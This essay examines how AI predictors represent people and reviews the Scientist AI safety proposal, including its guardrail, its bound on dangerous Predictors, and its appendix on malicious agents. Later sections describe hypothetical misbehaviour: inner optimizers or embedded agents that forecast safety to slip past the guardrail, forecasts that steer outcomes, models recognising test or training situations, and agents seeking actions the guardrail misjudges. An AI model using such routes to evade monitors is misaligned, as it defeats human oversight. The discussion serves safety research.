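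In one story, the florist Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the bouquet. The initial model contains only her observation and belief, and gives a 50% chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. Its score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the limit. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal probably wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 97% and the score to −0.195.

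Starting with a simple model matters because there are so many possible models. Zhang and colleagues count 30 for each moment of a story, so a story with 23 moments has about 10^34. In one such story, a man looking for salmon opens one cupboard after another and is about to open the microwave. AutoToM uses only this last action to estimate a 99.8% probability that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave.

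Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on 3,900 questions from five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and the number of tokens (pieces of text that the language model processes) per question. The figures come from the first version of the paper, dated February 2025.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment only | 68.7% | 7,200 |
| All moments | 78.0% | 21,600 |
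| Always the same mental states | 72.0% | 15,000 |
| Full AutoToM | 80.9% | 11,300 |

GPT-4o, the language model inside AutoToM, scored 63.4% when it answered directly. Hand-specified models scored 82.7%, only slightly more than AutoToM, which chooses the level of detail automatically. When AutoToM included every moment, it used nearly twice as many tokens and was less accurate, probably because irrelevant events interfered with its inferences. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the gap between AutoToM and direct answering may be smaller for newer models. The benchmark questions are about what characters in short stories think, and the answers are easier to score than forecasts of what real people will do.

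Two related systems also build a model for each question. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses a language model to fill in the goals, beliefs and costs of a Boltzmann-rational agent, on the principle that an observer may not need to consider all of someone's mental states. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system that writes a small probabilistic program for each task, with only the background variables that seem relevant.

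### People as short programs

Many questions about people can be answered without modeling their goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who can predict a pedestrian at a crossing from a shared routine, without knowing where she is going. The paper's system, ROTE, represents a person as a short computer program. Given about 20 observed moves, a language model writes 30 candidate programs in Python. Each program's starting weight is the probability the language model assigned to generating it. ROTE updates these weights using the observed moves, allowing for occasional errors, and predicts the next move by a weighted vote. With an error rate of 10% and six possible moves, each wrong prediction cuts a program's weight by a factor of about 45 relative to a program that predicted the move correctly.

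Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid where agents patrol or carry coloured blocks, and in a simulated home where language models control robots that do chores. The grid agents were either scripted or controlled by people. The table shows each method's best result across three small language models. The guessing row is based on the number of possible actions, six in the grid and 19 in the home.

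| Method | Scripted agents, next ten moves | People, next ten moves | Household robots, next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |

ROTE also beat a neural network trained to copy the agents' behaviour. The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against goal-based models, because AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models and had been designed around a much larger one. ROTE's accuracy in predicting human players' next moves did not differ significantly from that of human observers, who had watched three extra runs. The observers were better when the task had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better when the task was a routine, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down".

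The two systems also do their computing at different times. AutoToM makes about 30 calls to a language model for each question. ROTE does most of its computing at the start, when it writes the programs, and can then run them for many further steps with almost no extra computation. It can also reuse them in a new grid. Programs are therefore a natural default for routine behaviour, with goals and beliefs as the next level. Jha and colleagues leave automatic selection of the level to future work.

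A program can also represent a person's mistake. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) starts from a correct program for a puzzle with coloured grids and uses a language model to edit a few lines so that the program produces the wrong answer someone gave. If an edit means choosing one of 30 lines and one of 50 replacements, it takes about 11 bits to describe. The Boltzmann rule would treat the same mistake as noise, so it could not predict that the person will repeat it on the next puzzle.

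### A harm threshold of 1%

The value-minus-cost rule becomes simple when the answer feeds into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a guardrail must decide whether to let an AI agent take an action. The action is worth 1 unit if all goes well, and the possible harm is a loss of 100 units. The expected value is positive as long as the risk of harm is below about 1%, so the guardrail should block anything riskier.

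| Coarse estimate of the risk | Plausible range | What to do | Most that refining can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.05% to 0.8% | Allow | 0 |
| 0.6% | 0.1% to 4% | Refine the model | 0.38 |
| 5% | 2% to 9% | Block | 0 |

A detailed model might raise the 0.2% estimate to 0.7%, but the guardrail would still allow the action, so even a small amount of extra computing would be wasted. The 0.6% estimate is also below the limit, but its range extends above the limit, so a better model could change the decision.

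Suppose the detailed model would find a risk of either 0.1% or 4% in that case. The average has to be 0.6%, so the chance of finding 4% is about 13%. Allowing the action without refining is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on average. With the detailed model, the guardrail allows the action in the 87% of cases where the risk is 0.1% and the action is worth 0.9, and blocks it otherwise, for an average of 0.78. Refining gains 0.38, so the guardrail should do it if the computing costs less than that. Results nearer the middle of the range would reduce the gain.

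The size of the harm matters as much as the uncertainty. If the harm were only 10, the limit would be 10%, and even the 4% risk would not justify a closer look.

### When the coarse model is confidently wrong

The method relies on the coarse model's range being accurate. If the true risk is 10% whenever the range for the 0.2% estimate is wrong, allowing every action with that estimate is still worthwhile on average as long as the range is wrong in fewer than about 8% of cases. But an agent that looks for actions the guardrail misjudges could push this share far above 8%.

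AutoToM's stopping rule accepts a model with two hidden mental states as soon as the model gives one of two answers a probability of about 64%, whether or not that answer is right. The initial model of Kavya happened to be uncertain. If it had given a 90% probability that she knew about the damage, it would have scored −0.365 and AutoToM would have stopped with the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes fails to recognise that a mental state is relevant. This failure is hardest to notice when the smaller model gives one answer a high probability.

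A system can use surprise as a second trigger. If the nurse's routine predicts that she takes the 8:40 tram but she walks three days in a row, ROTE's weights collapse, which shows that the system needs a better model. This works for small decisions that people repeat, but not for a theft that happens once, because the surprise comes after the harm.

The system could also run the detailed model on a random sample of questions, say one in 100, whether or not they fall within the coarse model's range. If the coarse model is badly wrong on 2% of questions, 100 checks have an 87% chance of revealing at least one error. But these checks simulate people in detail even when the coarse model may have described them well, so they bring back some of the detailed simulation the method was meant to avoid.

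### Levels that contradict each other

A system that answers different questions at different levels of detail may also contradict itself. Suppose the goal-based model gives a 90% probability that the nurse sets off on foot before 8:45, and an emulation run for another question gives a 30% probability that she is still at the stop at 8:45. These can't both be right, because only one of the two events can happen and their probabilities add up to 120%. Someone who wanted a particular decision could then get it by choosing which question to ask.

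Causal abstraction is the formal account of when a coarse model agrees with a detailed one. It concerns interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter would. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) states the condition as two routes that must lead to the same place:

$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big)$$

*M_L* is the detailed model, *M_H* the coarse one, *u* the circumstances and *i* an intervention. The function τ summarises a detailed outcome in coarse terms, and τ_U and ω do the same for the circumstances and the intervention. The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome, while the right side is the result of summarising the circumstances and the intervention first and then running the coarse model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a common form of this, in which each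 coarse variable stands for a cluster of detailed ones.

Suppose a detailed model scores the nurse's blister *b* and tiredness *t* from 0 to 2, and she walks if 2*b* + *t* is at most 3. A coarse model adds the two scores into a single "discomfort" score, *b* + *t*, and predicts that she walks if it is at most 2. In the records, a longer shift always raises both scores equally.

| Situation | *b* | *t* | Detailed model | Coarse model |
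|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short shift | 0 | 0 | Walks | Walks |
| Normal shift | 1 | 1 | Walks | Walks |
| Long shift | 2 | 2 | Doesn't walk | Doesn't walk |
| Long shift, then a nap | 2 | 0 | Doesn't walk | Walks |
| Long shift, blister treated | 0 | 2 | Walks | Walks |

The coarse model fits every record but fails after the nap. Changing its limit would not fix this, because the nap and the treatment both leave her with a discomfort of 2, and she walks after only one of them. The summary has to change, for example to 2*b* + *t*. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, a coarse model trained to match a detailed one on observations is not guaranteed to match it under interventions.

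Checking the condition fully would require running the detailed model under every intervention, which is what the coarse model is meant to avoid. A forecaster may also not need exact agreement. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) distinguishes several notions of abstraction and suggests that the weaker ones will suit some applications better. For the guardrail, it would be enough if the two models' estimates always fell on the same side of the 1% limit.

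### Strategic agents and the remaining simulations

Questions about strategic agents are the most likely to trigger detailed simulation. A fraudster's success depends on how he words his messages and how his victims and the guardrail respond, so a coarse estimate of the harm will have a wide range. The harm is also large, which lowers the limit on how wide that range can be before the model simulates in detail.

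The experiments offer some support for this. When Jha and colleagues forced ROTE's programs into a strict list of states and transitions, accuracy on the household robots, which pursue goals with partial information, fell from 54% to 44% with one language model. They suggest that inferring goals and beliefs may work better there. With another language model, though, the strict form did slightly better, within the margin of error. AutoToM's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 95% for questions about where an object is to 55% for questions with four layers of beliefs about beliefs. None of these tests involved an agent trying to mislead the predictor or used anything close to an emulation.

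There is also evidence that strategic behaviour can be modelled in less detail than it seems to need. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that people planned around others' mental states in one experiment. It suggests, however, that people may do this only when they have no alternative, because it takes so much effort, or that persuasion relies on other strategies altogether. If most persuaders use stock techniques, a short program could predict their behaviour.

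Suppose a system answers a million questions a day, 1% of them about strategic agents. If 20% of those questions trigger a detailed simulation and 0.1% of the others do, the system runs about 3,000 simulations a day instead of a million, two thirds of them of strategic agents. This reduces the number of simulated people who might suffer by 99.7%. It does less to prevent simulated agents from recognising their situation or steering the output, because one capable agent might be enough to cause these problems and the system selects the most worrying agents for full simulation.

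A developer could forbid the most detailed level, but the guardrail would then have to decide on the 0.6% action with the coarse model alone. If it allows the action, there is up to a 13% chance that the risk is really 4%. If it blocks the action, it gives up 0.4 units of expected value, and it will do so most often for actions involving other strategic agents.

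## The Scientist AI proposal and the agents in its theories

In Scientist AI, the level of detail in which the world model represents people depends on how theories are weighed, rather than on rules set by a developer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors described the design in 2025 and published a formal safety argument for its central component in 2026.

### Theories and a network that answers from them

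In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues separate a world model, which generates theories, from an inference machine, which answers questions. A theory is a set of statements in ordinary or formal language, with links showing which statements cause which. One theory of the nurse might link "the 8:40 tram is cancelled" and "she wants to be on the ward by nine" to "she walks". Theories start with a simplicity prior and gain or lose weight according to how well they fit the data. The inference machine should then give the average answer of all the theories:

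$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T w(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

*X* is the question with its context, *Y* is a possible answer, and *D* is the data. Averaging limits the damage one bad theory can do. If the risk of an action is 5% under theories with 99.9% of the weight and zero under a theory with the remaining 0.1%, the average is 4.995%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit still blocks the action. Ordinary training may settle on a single explanation that fits the data, and that explanation could be the bad one.

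Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks approximate both the theory generator and the inference machine. The first learns to generate theories in proportion to their weight, and the second learns partly from artificial cases that the theories produce. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large network. AlphaGo could practise on as many games as its developers had the computing power to generate from the rules. Likewise, once the theories are good, accuracy should depend on the available computing power. Researchers have so far tried these methods only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write.

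The 2026 paper calls the network that answers questions the Predictor. It adds an Explainer, which proposes statements that might help answer a question. The Predictor can answer in one pass, or it can judge how likely each of the Explainer's statements is and then average over several sets of them.

Neither the design sections of the 2025 paper nor the 2026 paper specifies how detailed a theory's model of an agent should be. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat theories as programs of unlimited length, so a theory could contain either a goal-based model of a nurse or an emulation of one. They list intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe and the system can only infer. They do not say whether an intention should be one variable or a pattern spread over millions of variables, and they leave a better treatment of abstraction to later work.

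### Theories that are costly to compute

The closest thing to a rule about detail in the 2025 paper is an argument that limited computing power counts against very detailed theories. To weigh a theory, the system needs the probability that the theory gave to the data. Calculating this exactly usually takes too much computation, so the inference machine estimates it. A very detailed theory gives high probability to only a few outcomes, and a machine with limited computing power may fail to find them. It then underestimates how well the theory fits the data and gives the theory less weight.

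Bengio and colleagues use quantum physics to illustrate how the best theory depends on the question. Its equations can predict the properties of small systems through simulation, but larger systems require too much computation. Chemical theories are less general and less exact, but the machine can use them for these larger systems, so they are given more weight. For still larger systems, biological concepts replace chemical ones.

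People fit naturally at the end of this series, with goals and beliefs taking over where biology becomes too expensive. One can write the argument as a total in bits, as for the two kinds of prior:

$$\text{total}(T) = \ell(T) + n\,\big(h_T + e_T\big)$$

Here *ℓ(T)* is the theory's length, *n* is the number of observations, *h* is the bits per observation with exact inference, and *e* is the extra bits caused by approximation. In the earlier constructed example, the goal-based model took 306 bits plus 0.63 bits per action, and the emulation took 5,000 bits plus 0.40 bits per action. Suppose the machine can run the goal-based model exactly but the emulation only approximately.

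| Extra bits per action for the emulation | Its apparent bits per action | When it overtakes the goal-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | Never |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | After about 171,000 actions |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | After about 37,000 actions |
| 0 | 0.40 | After about 20,600 actions |

Unlike the speed prior's one-time penalty of 30 bits on the slower emulation, the approximation error recurs with every observation, so more data cannot make up for it. As long as the error stays above about 0.23 bits per action, the learner favors the goal-based model, however many actions it observes.

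More computing removes the network's preference for theories of people that take little computation, and the 2025 paper presents this as a strength. Bengio and colleagues say that the network's answers approach the exact posterior as computing grows, and the exact posterior uses a simplicity prior that doesn't penalize running time. The preference would disappear for some theories long before others. A large computer can run an emulation that takes 2^50 steps per action, but not a simulation of the universe that takes 10^120 steps. Limits on computing therefore protect much better against simulated universes than against simulated people.

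Even when computing is limited, the argument favours whatever takes little of it to approximate, which need not be a goal. For a strong chess player, it may be a table of habits, or a network that has learned a planner's results in advance. The choice of training questions also matters, because training will favour theories that leave out detail no question needs. A system trained mainly to guard against fraud would be more likely to keep detailed theories of fraudsters.

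The system must find theories before it can weigh them. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to a visually impaired person looking for mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories. For people, these would include economists' models of rational choice and wiring maps of brains, so the system's first theories of agents would differ in their level of detail.

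The inference machine would also learn from artificial situations generated by theories, possibly in very large numbers. If emulations are favored over goal-based models, each generated case about a person could mean running a detailed simulation of her. If such simulations can suffer, training could cause much more suffering than answering questions would. The 2025 design sections do not discuss this.

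### Why hidden agendas should lose weight

A theory could explain the data and also contain an agent with plans of its own. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why such theories should have lower posterior probability, though they say this threat needs more research. The agent's agenda takes extra bits to state, and ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024. Working out a long-term plan also uses computing that the network needs for its predictions, so the theory would fit the data less well.

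The first reason works for goal-based agents, as it did for the nurse with a hidden second aim. A thousand versions of a theory, each adding a different 20-bit agenda, would together have only about 0.1% of the weight of the theory without an agenda. The first reason fails if the agents and their aims arise from short laws, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior.

The second reason covers that case, but only while computing is scarce. It also assumes that the plan reduces accuracy during training. If the agent waits for a certain date, the network doesn't have to work out the plan until it is asked about that date. That leaves the computation needed to run a whole world to get the agent, which is unlikely to become negligible for a fully simulated universe, however much computing power grows.

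### Separating claims from facts

Most text records what people said, which may be false. A network trained to continue text learns what a person would write next, and Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the alternative as asking what is probably true. The 2026 paper therefore treats direct measurements, results of executed code and proven statements as facts. It treats everything else as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a forecast that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The record states who made the forecast, and the Predictor still has to estimate whether it is true.

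Whenever a communication act makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its possible explanations. Suppose a nurse writes on a form that she was late because her tram was cancelled. Trams are cancelled on 5% of mornings. She writes this 90% of the time when it is true, and 10% of the time when it is false because she needs an excuse. The probability of a cancellation is then

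$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%$$

If three colleagues independently write the same thing, it rises to 97%. If two of them copied the first, it stays at 32%.

This calculation needs a model of the people making the claims. Labelling most of the data as communication acts turns it into data about human behaviour, so theories of agents matter more to the system than they would in a database of facts. A single number for honesty is enough in the example, but it would be too simple to model a fraudster who tells the truth for months to build trust.

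Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data better than claims alone. One fact about a compound can explain many people's reports, while a theory without that fact has to explain each report separately. They call this a premise that researchers should test. They also assume that phrases will keep their ordinary meanings because each has to fit with paraphrases, contradictions and measurements. This is more plausible for phrases about compounds than for phrases about intentions, which nobody can measure. As the dieter's case showed, what a person says and does can fit opposite goals, and the meaning of "she intends to steal" would rest on that ambiguous evidence.

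The 2026 paper says that, with enough computing, the Predictor should correctly report whether the posterior probability of an intention lies within a given range. Its answers would then accurately reflect the state of the evidence, which may leave the intention uncertain. If the prior gives similar weight to a goal and its reverse, the posterior probability of the intention may be close to 50%.

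### Training without rewards for consequences

A predictor can be accurate and still push events in one direction, as the displayed forecast of a chess fork did. The 2026 paper proposes rules meant to keep training from favouring such influence. Under these rules, developers must not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people receive its answers. The Predictor learns to forecast consequences, but its score depends only on how closely it matches the posterior for a fixed set of data. Any later observations of its answers' effects can be used only in a new training run, as part of a larger data set.

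A number that moves one step left or right at a time illustrates the rule. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A system with the goal of moving the number to +5 could forecast 75% when the number is below +5 and 25% when it is above, and its forecasts would always be accurate.

The prior treats left and right alike, so Bengio and colleagues require the forecasts to be symmetrical. If *b(z)* is the amount by which the forecast at position *z* exceeds 50%, then

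$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

A forecast of 75% at +2 then requires a forecast of 25% at −2, which pushes the number away from +5. A Predictor that satisfies the rule therefore cannot steer towards +5 from every position, but it could still steer towards zero, because that goal is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the system's questions can express them.

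They require the training process to have this symmetry. A finished Predictor may still violate it through ordinary errors, so they also need to argue that harmful errors are rare.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The designers first choose a harmful event *H*, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to calculate how much higher the log-odds of *H* are if the answer is released than if it is withheld. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so going from a 0.1% chance to a 0.2% chance adds about 0.69. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit α.

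A Predictor is dangerous if its whole deployment behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a second limit, *A_safe*, compared with withholding every answer. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this judgement. The bound on the chance that training has produced such a Predictor at step *t* is

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

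Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by grouping all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band. At any training step, the dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most *C_bad* times *R_shell*. Averaging over the bands gives the same bound for the overall probability of a dangerous Predictor.

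If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a million, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. The theorem assumes only that *C_bad* is finite. A finite value always exists when the number of bands is finite, because a fraction cannot exceed one, but it may be so large that the bound exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. The bound is therefore useful only if both terms are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

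| Assumption in the wider safety argument | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Perfect training would produce a dangerous system |
| The prior and the data are neutral | Someone could build the harm into the target |
| Training gets no signal from consequences | Training could search for dangerous Predictors |
| The harm takes many coordinated errors, or very large ones | One ordinary mistake could be enough |

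Checking each answer does not guarantee the first assumption, because small risks can add up, as they did with the hospital agent's orders. If α is 0.01 and 1,000 answers each add 0.009 to the log-odds, together they can raise a 0.01% risk to about 45%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would have to establish how the small increases combine, and they suggest a limit on the total risk.

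### Rare errors and errors with a common cause

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a mental-health chatbot to explain why dangerous Predictors should be rare. In their example, severely harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

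An appendix gives a geometric version, which treats a Predictor's errors as a vector in a space with one dimension for each question. In an example with a million questions, 10,000 are relevant to the harm. If the vector points in a random direction, the relevant questions account for about 1% of its squared length on average. If the harm requires them to account for at least 2%, the chance of that is less than one in 10^849. To overcome such odds, training would need a great deal of accidental information about where the dangerous Predictors lie.

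However, errors about agents are unlikely to be independent. A network that represents every chatbot with the same goal-based model, "it wants to comfort the user", might overlook gradual manipulation in all 10,000 judgements. If the chance that the network makes this mistake is 1%, the chance that it overlooks the manipulation every time is also about 1%. Bengio and colleagues concede that their rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss and that many Predictors share.

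Limits on computation make such errors more likely. If the exact posterior favours an emulation but the network has only enough capacity for a goal-based model, the network will differ from the posterior wherever the two models disagree, often in the same direction. The design partly addresses this by requiring training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. Ten thousand wrong answers of the same kind would then raise the loss, and training would tend to correct them if the network had the capacity.

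If there is only enough data to support the goal-based model, the posterior contains the same mistake. A Predictor that copies the posterior then counts as safe, because safety is judged against the posterior. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

### Malicious agents inside the posterior

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because updating on data does not give it a goal that its answers could advance. They also argue that if a malicious agent dominated the theories, people could detect it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. Such an agent should also make the guardrail more cautious, because an accurate theory of the agent would predict the harm it does.

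This works for agents that a theory describes openly. If theories in which a supplier is a fraudster have 30% of the weight and give a payment a 20% chance of ending in theft, they alone add 6 percentage points to the estimated risk, and a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the payment. A theory that makes harm certain reaches that limit with 1% of the weight. An auditor who samples 300 explanations in proportion to their weight has a 95% chance of seeing such a theory at least once. Explanations should therefore usually reveal an agent that matters to the guardrail, if they describe it as an agent.

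| Where the agent is | Do explanations reveal it? | Does the harm estimate rise? |
|---|---|---|
| A theory states its goal | Yes | Yes, if the theory predicts the harm |
| It arises from detailed rules | Only if the network recognises the pattern | Yes, if the network can compute the result |
| It controls the theory's forecasts | Perhaps not | Not if it forecasts safety |
| It is in the network's weights, outside any theory | Perhaps not | Not if it lowers the estimate |

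A theory can raise the harm estimate even if it represents an agent only implicitly. Suppose an emulated hospital worker steals tablets because of a pattern across a million simulated neurons. The theory can predict the missing tablets without a variable for his intention, but only if the network runs the emulation well enough to reach the theft. The argument about compute implies that the network will often approximate instead. An auditor who asks whether the worker intends to steal needs the network to translate the pattern into words, which is the latent knowledge problem again. His intention is therefore easier to detect in a goal-based model, which already has a variable for it that the auditor can ask about.

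The appendix's argument about caution is weakest when an agent controls a theory's forecasts, as in Christiano's argument, because it assumes that those forecasts include the harm the agent would cause. An agent that wanted its plan to pass the guardrail would make the theory forecast safety, and giving the theory more weight would then lower the harm estimate. The defences against this case are the prior, the computation needed to run the agent's world, and the assumption that the target is neutral.

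On the possibility of an inner optimizer in the weights, Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal representations may never appear in the Explainer's statements. They argue that a dangerous optimizer must either show itself in the explanations or make a long series of coordinated errors, which the bound is meant to make improbable. This argument depends on coordinated errors being rare, and shared models of agents put that in doubt. Their other safeguard is that a false explanation should clash with the probabilities of its own statements. This works better for false claims about chemistry than for false claims about motives, where several incompatible stories may fit equally well.

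### Does the system know its situation?

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that Scientist AI has no situational awareness because it has no memory between questions. Each question starts a fresh run, so the same input gives the same output. They also advise wording questions so that they don't refer to the AI, or stipulating that its answer has no effect on the world. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the wider aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting the system's goals and its means of acting.

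A system without memory can still recognise its circumstances. Li and colleagues found that 12 language models could often identify whether a single record came from a test. Similarly, a system asked whether releasing an answer would increase harm could infer that it is serving as a guardrail.

The 2026 design also requires the Predictor to represent its own answers. A published price forecast can move the price, so the Predictor must be able to predict what happens if it releases a particular number. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on toy situations where forecasts affect outcomes. The guardrail's questions may include a history of earlier ones, which restores some of the memory that the network lacks. The 2025 claim is therefore too strong for the later design. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the Predictor keeps no memory of its own and that training does not reward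 it for using knowledge of its situation to change events.

The people in the Scientist AI's theories may also need beliefs about the Predictor. To forecast how a trader reacts to a published price, a theory has to include how much she trusts the Predictor. If the theory emulates her thinking, she might also wonder whether the Predictor is simulating her.

### Objections and experiments

Critics of the 2025 proposal say that a system without goals can still give dangerous answers. If someone asks it how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the research. Bengio and colleagues had already warned that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to check such questions and answers, and say that laws and treaties are also needed. The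 2026 theorem does not cover misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor.

Another objection is that a system that only observes cannot learn what causes what, because different causal theories can fit the same correlations. One answer is that the system can use the order of events, since causes come before their effects, and people's descriptions of causes, which are usually correct. Another is that it can propose experiments for people to run. The objection still has some force for theories about people, because even an experiment may not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

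Critics also expect companies with AI agents to make discoveries faster. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate, audited software can search, run code and gather information while the Predictor itself has no goals. They restrict this to tools that help answer the current question, and leave the design of a full agent to later work. Their argument does not establish whether a Predictor with these tools could compete, which is an empirical question.

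The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It cites an experiment from the same year, by several members of the same group, on whether language models can recognise random disturbances to their internal activations. Bengio and colleagues mention it as a possible sign that models could detect when they are being trained. The experiment used existing language models, so it does not test the new design. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

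Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests for a working system. Researchers could ask the system about a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and check whether the answers differ as they should. They could also search for dangerous Predictors among those whose losses fall in the same range. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous ones are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

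Testing how much detail the system uses to represent people would need a different design. Researchers could train a small version on records of the nurse's mornings and data on how a sedative affects the brain, then ask it how the nurse would respond to free taxis and to the sedative. A system with only a goal-based model should predict the response to free taxis but not to the sedative. If the system began to predict the sedative's effect when given more computing power and the same data, that would suggest that computing power affects which theories of people it uses.
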